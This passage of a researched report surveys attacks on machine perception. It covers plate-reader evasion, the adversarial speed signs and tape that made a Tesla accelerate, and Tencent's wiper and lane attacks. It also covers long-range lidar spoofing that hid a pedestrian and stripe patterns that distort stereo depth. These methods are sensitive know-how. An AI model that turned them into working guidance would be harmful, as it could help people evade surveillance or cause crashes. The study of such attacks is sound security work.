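Drivers caught by police have used much simpler equipment. On 8 January 2026, officers in Altamonte Springs, Florida, stopped a car with an obscured plate and found a remote-controlled cover. They seized the cover and issued a criminal citation, according to FOX 13's *Police stop driver in Altamonte Springs for using remote-controlled license plate cover* (2026). A defence lawyer told the station that using such a device can bring up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine.

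A cover works on every optical plate reader, whatever its software, and leaves no characters for a partial match. Toll evaders have the same options. An official panel estimated that New York's transport authority lost about $46 million in 2022 to toll evasion, which includes covered, altered and forged plates as well as unpaid bills. According to Gizmodo, the most common suggestions in privacy forums are still reflective sprays and plate shields, which are almost always illegal.

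The Florida case also shows why a careful criminal might want a subtler method. The officers noticed the car because they couldn't see its plate. A computed border that left every character readable would not have given them that reason to stop the car, although they might have wondered about the border.

A pattern that hides one car is of little use to an opponent who wants to stop a camera recording everyone. Some people attack the camera instead. Anderson reports that vandals have sawn down, shot, painted or driven into Flock cameras in at least 36 states. A man in Minnesota protests by blocking one with a sign on the end of a roof rake. The campaign group DeFlock says at least 100 cities have deactivated such cameras or cancelled contracts.

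None of the published accounts of these projects mentions a driver charged for using a computed pattern. Court records could contain an unrecognized case, because a prosecutor can charge a driver with obscuring a plate without asking how the driver designed the obstruction.

An operator might not recognize one either, because plate readers produce plenty of errors on their own. Anderson cites a 2024 analysis by a Californian police department, which found misread plates in 71% of the alerts that Flock sent it. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) misinterprets this as meaning that the cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Wanted cars are rare, so even an accurate reader can send mostly false alerts. Suppose 100,000 cars pass and ten of them are wanted. If the software recognizes all ten but misreads 25 innocent plates as wanted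 ones, 25 of its 35 alerts (71%) are wrong, although those errors affect only 0.025% of the cars.

Those ordinary errors make attacks harder to find, because a border that made the software report a wanted number would produce one more false alert among many.

### Privacy, plate offences and malice

A protester or a burglar can use the same computed pattern. Jordan says he doesn't mind police reading his plate but objects to tracking without a warrant. Harari's page says that Scarecrow is not meant for evading the police while committing a crime, and Swearingen wants people to be able to "opt out of being tracked". None of the three can control how other people use their software or patterns.

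If Kalidasu and Ganapathy are right about Texas law, someone who uses their border only to keep a trip to a rally private commits no crime, so the use is not malicious, as with the optimized scarf in the station. A burglar who uses it to drive away from a break-in uses it maliciously, even if the border itself is legal.

A driver in Florida who sticks an overlay on a plate purely for privacy is a borderline case. State law prohibits altering or obscuring a plate, so the driver is deliberately committing an offence and the use is malicious by the definition applied here, but the alteration is the only crime. It makes more sense to record such drivers separately from burglars, because counting them together would exaggerate the criminal use of adversarial examples and make the count depend on which state the drivers were in. For body wraps, Cluley points out that even the legal position is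 unsettled.

| Case | Stage affected | Optimized? | Malicious? | Deployed system? | Confirmed attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's overlays | Finding and reading the plate | No, random patterns sorted by result | No | No, his own tests | His own account |
| Scarecrow | Finding the plate | Yes | No | No, simulation only | No attack on a camera |
| SPAR | Finding and reading the plate | Yes | No | No, tests on open-source software | Researchers' own account |
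| Digital plates | Recognition by commercial readers | Yes | No | No, staged tests | Researchers' own account |
| Wrapped Yaris | Finding the vehicle | Yes | No | No, a staged test of a real camera | The team's own account |
| Florida plate cover | Reading the plate | No | Yes, if the police are right | Unclear, as no camera is mentioned | Police account only |

Patterned clothing could soon change the entries in the "Deployed system?" column. Once buyers wear it past working cameras, deployed systems will process optimized inputs every day, mostly from people with no malicious intent. If a buyer wore a patterned hoodie to steal from a shop and the camera's software failed to flag them, the case would be unusually easy to confirm, because police could seize the hoodie, ask noRecognition for the design file, and compare the software's output on the shop's footage with its output on video of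 someone in a plain hoodie.

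## Cars and lidar: working demonstrations and the record of real attacks

Cars are the most studied target for attacks on machine perception. Researchers have made production cars misread speed signs and steer into the oncoming lane, but they staged those attacks to find weaknesses. None of the perception cases in MITRE's catalogue is an attack on a road vehicle.

An attack can make an automated car misread a sign without changing what the car does. The car's software usually combines detections over time, and often from several sensors, before it plans a path and steers or brakes. In a car with driver assistance, the person at the wheel can also step in.

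### Altered signs

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman tested adversarial speed signs on a production car. They could see only the final output of the car's sign reader. They designed the signs using their own classifier and limited the changes to shades of grey so that the pattern might pass for wear or sun damage.

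The team expected few signs to transfer, so it tested about 1,500 of them on a television before printing any. A camera photographed the screen from different angles, and a second classifier labeled the photos. About 100 signs fooled that classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it recognized the original sign. The team printed a selection and drove the car past them on a test track in Israel at 30 to 70 km/h.

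About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign reader on almost every lap, counting those that froze it for about a minute. That percentage covers only signs that had passed the screening, so a typical computed sign would probably work much less often. The experiment recorded only the sign reader's output.

In 2020 the security company McAfee described an attack that affected a car's speed. Its researchers had computed stickers that made a webcam classifier misread a 35 mph sign, and the stickers also made two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras read the limit as 85. The team then removed stickers to see when the attack would fail. It still worked with a single two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

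With cruise control engaged, one of the Teslas began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the researchers braked well before it reached that speed. The attack seemed to work only with the first version of the feature, and only if the driver double-tapped a lever. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not make the mistake in a very limited test.

The tape is good evidence that attackers rarely need optimization. The researchers got to it by first working with computed stickers, but anyone might have guessed that tape could make a 3 look more like an 8.

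### Four recent cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later ran the broadest test of production cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried to hide signs from four models sold in 2023 and 2024. They agreed not to reveal which result belonged to which car, but chose the four from a published list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

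The researchers used three published attack methods, including Eykholt's, and designed each pattern on two surrogate models. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limit signs, with one car recognizing both, which gave 30 combinations of method, surrogate model, car and sign type. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

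The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, which were both attacks on the same car's stop-sign reader. One of these used Eykholt's method. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The researchers judged success by the sign shown to the driver, so these results don't show how the cars would have driven.

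Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for as little as one second. They kept it in memory for at least a minute after the researchers had taken it away, and cleared it only on passing the place where it had stood. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to report a false sign has to succeed only once. If there are *k* such moments and the attack works at each with independent probability *a*, then

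$$P_{\text{hide}} = a^k \qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1-(1-a)^k$$

If an attack has a 90% chance (*a*) of working at each of ten moments, it hides the sign at all ten only 35% of the time, but a false sign is almost certain to register at least once. With *a* at 50%, the chance of hiding the sign falls to 0.1%, while the chance of a false sign registering is still 99.9%. Neighbouring video frames are similar, so the real difference would be smaller.

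Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason for the failures, but their results show that it can't be the only one. The car that missed the altered stop signs had this memory. The other car that recognized stop signs didn't, yet it resisted all six attacks. Poor transfer from the surrogate models would better explain its resistance.

The low speed may also have made the attacks harder. The sign has to stay hidden while the car covers the last 50 metres, which takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph.

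### Wipers and lane markings

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes attacks on a Tesla that the lab's researchers had already hacked. They could feed images directly into the network that detects rain and read its score. Each attempt took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need huge numbers of queries. So they started with 50 random noise patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards the best patterns found so far. The score rose from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers turned on.

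That attack was digital. For a physical version, Tencent Keen Security Lab put a television in front of the car and used the car's responses to choose a picture that made the wipers run on a dry windscreen. Tesla replied that drivers would not encounter a television in front of their windscreen and that the fault was not a safety issue.

The attack on steering was simpler. The researchers first tried to hide a lane line, but the patches they needed were so conspicuous that they thought a driver would notice. They then stuck a few small markers on the ground at a junction. The car, which was steering itself, treated the markers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming one. The researchers do not report using a search to choose the markers' positions. In 2021 researchers from Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University used a program to design such markings, which also led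 a Tesla into the oncoming lane.

Tesla said a driver could easily override the system and should always be ready to do so. People are supposed to use driver assistance that way, but an inattentive driver would have little time to react in the middle of a junction.

### False returns and misleading shapes

A lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times their reflections. The distance to an object is

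$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between sending the pulse and receiving its reflection. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. A reflection that takes 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this in many directions to build up a cloud of points, and software then looks for cars and people in the cloud.

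In lidar spoofing, an attacker shines a laser into the sensor. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires makes it record a point 15 metres away, whether or not anything is there. The attacker has to know where the lidar is pointing at each instant to draw a false wall, but can hide a real object just by flooding the sensor with rapid pulses so that it loses the genuine reflections. These attacks resemble GPS spoofing and jamming because they corrupt the measurement and don't require searching for an input that fools a model.

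In an optimized-object attack, the attacker instead computes a shape, makes it, and puts it on or near the road. The lidar measures every distance to the object correctly, but the resulting point cloud causes the model to miss the object or misclassify it. Only this kind of attack uses an adversarial example in the same sense as patches and computed glasses do.

Spoofing used to work only at short range, on lidars that were stationary or moving slowly. In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented a longer-range system in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. An infrared camera locates the lidar from about 110 metres away by detecting its laser light, and a motor keeps the attacking lasers pointed at it.

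The team drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. If a car first detected a person in its path from 20 metres away and took half a second to react, it would hit them at about 39 km/h.

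Some newer lidars send pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and ignore reflections that don't match that gap. The researchers adapted their attack to these lidars, but their road tests give weaker evidence. At 60 km/h the attack always worked beyond 40 metres, but its success rate fell to 50% between 20 and 30 metres. At that closer distance the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time without any attack, so it is hard to tell how much the lasers contributed.

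No driving software was in control of that car. In a separate test, the researchers attacked a small development vehicle run by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car without the attack, but under attack it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it at no more than 5 km/h. It also stopped for a false wall at up to 15 km/h. The vehicle's lidar was an older type with a predictable scan. Many newer lidars vary their timing, which defeats the false-wall attack.

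The results show that spoofing can cause a collision when the software relies on lidar, but not that it would work on a commercial robotaxi, which may have defences that outsiders can't see. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on sensors, similarly describes a collision as depending on the attack being sustained and on lidar outweighing the other sensors.

### Stripes that change an object's distance

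A stereo camera judges distance by comparing pictures from two lenses side by side. It finds the same detail in both and measures how far the detail has shifted:

$$Z = \frac{f\,B}{s}$$

Here *Z* is the distance, *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the lenses and *s* is the shift in pixels. If *f* is 1,000 and the lenses are 12 cm apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every four pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 16 or 8 pixels, which puts the object at 7.5 or 15 metres.

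In *Illusion of Depth*, published in September, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can control this error using simple repeating patterns. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. On the ZED2, a commercial camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Deep-learning models that estimate depth had a similar weakness.

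University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of this attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The researchers worked at a closed test site, and the cameras used are sold for robots and research as well as vehicles, so the result is weak evidence about any particular car on sale.

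Other researchers have optimized patterns for the same purpose. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that repeating a computed texture worked poorly, and optimized the spacing too. The Florida result suggests that an attacker who understands how stereo matching works may not need to optimize the pattern. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida work, also points out that something like a striped fence can cause the error by accident. An investigator who found such a pattern at a crash scene would therefore still have to show that somebody put it there on purpose.

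| Test | Optimized input? | Effect on perception | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues, speed signs | Yes | About 40% of selected signs fooled the reader | Not measured |
| McAfee, tape on a sign | No | Read 35 as 85 | Began to accelerate |
| Wang and colleagues, hidden signs | Yes | 2 of 30 combinations worked | Not measured |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab, screen | Yes | Reported rain | Wipers started |
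| Tencent Keen Security Lab, road markers | No sign | Reported a false lane | Entered the oncoming lane |
| Sato and colleagues, car at 60 km/h | No | Missed a pedestrian | Not tested |
| Sato and colleagues, slow Autoware vehicle | No | Missed a mock car, reported a false wall | Hit the mock car, stopped for the wall |
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues, repeating pattern | No | Misjudged distance | Emergency braking triggered |

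Every change in speed or direction in the table came from an attack that is not known to have used an optimization search. The computed road markings from 2021 show that optimized inputs can also cause such changes.

### What people have done to automated cars

People have deliberately interfered with automated cars on public roads, mostly by force. In the late 2010s, Arizona residents threw rocks at Waymo's test cars and slashed their tyres. Crowds burned Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco in 2024 and Los Angeles in 2025. In 2023, campaigners in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. None of these incidents required a computed pattern or lidar spoofing.

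The cones come closest to an attack on perception, but the campaigners exploited the car's rules rather than a model's mistake. There was a real cone in front of the sensors, and stopping was a cautious response to it.

Tesla told Tencent in 2019 that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected by any of the research" in Tencent's report. The company was well placed to hear about strange behaviour by its cars, but it had an interest in saying this and could report only attacks it had recognized. The statement is now more than seven years old.

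Public crash records could add to this, but even if a thorough search found no attacks, that would not prove that none had happened. A car that obeys a taped speed sign and then crashes may be recorded as speeding. Someone would have to examine the sign to discover the attack, and McAfee found that many people who looked at its taped sign didn't realize it had been altered. Recall notices are even less likely to mention an attacker, because they describe a defect and the manufacturer's planned fix.

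Lidar spoofing leaves nothing at the roadside and uses light that people can't see, but it does leave traces in the sensor's data. Sato and colleagues say the flood of pulses produces a distinctive random pattern of points that software should be able to detect fairly easily. A robotaxi company that stored the data from a crash could also compare the lidar's false wall with the camera's view of an empty road. Investigators would have much less evidence from a private car that keeps little data.

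### Little to gain, or too hard to do?

One explanation for the lack of known attacks is that offenders have no use for them. Crashing a stranger's car earns nothing, and anyone who wants to cause a crash can do so without touching any software. In 1997, for example, a Florida jury convicted three people of manslaughter after three teenagers died at a junction where a stop sign was down, although an appeal court later overturned the verdicts. A robber who wants to stop a robotaxi can stand in front of it, because it is designed to avoid hitting people.

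Sato and colleagues argue that somebody might use lidar spoofing to damage the reputation of self-driving cars because, unlike throwing rocks, it attacks the technology itself. A staged failure could do more damage than a vandalized car if the public blamed the software. But the attacker would need costly equipment and would have to keep the lasers secret. The people who have set out to stop robotaxis used traffic cones and fire, which fits the economic explanation. Nobody seems to have asked them whether they considered anything more technical, so the evidence about motive is indirect.

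The other explanation is that cars tolerate brief errors. The 28 failures in 30 combinations support it, as does the memory for signs, at least for attacks that hide something. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail could have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

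That tolerance is much weaker against false objects and false signs. The memory that protects a car when a sign is hidden also preserves false signs, and half a second of a repeating pattern triggered emergency braking. The Tesla that sped up for a strip of tape had no effective protection either. Technical resistance can help to explain why nobody is known to have used a computed sticker to hide a stop sign from a car, but it can't explain why offenders haven't used tape or stripes, which are cheap and have worked in tests. A lack of motive explains that better, unless some attacks have been mistaken for ordinary crashes.
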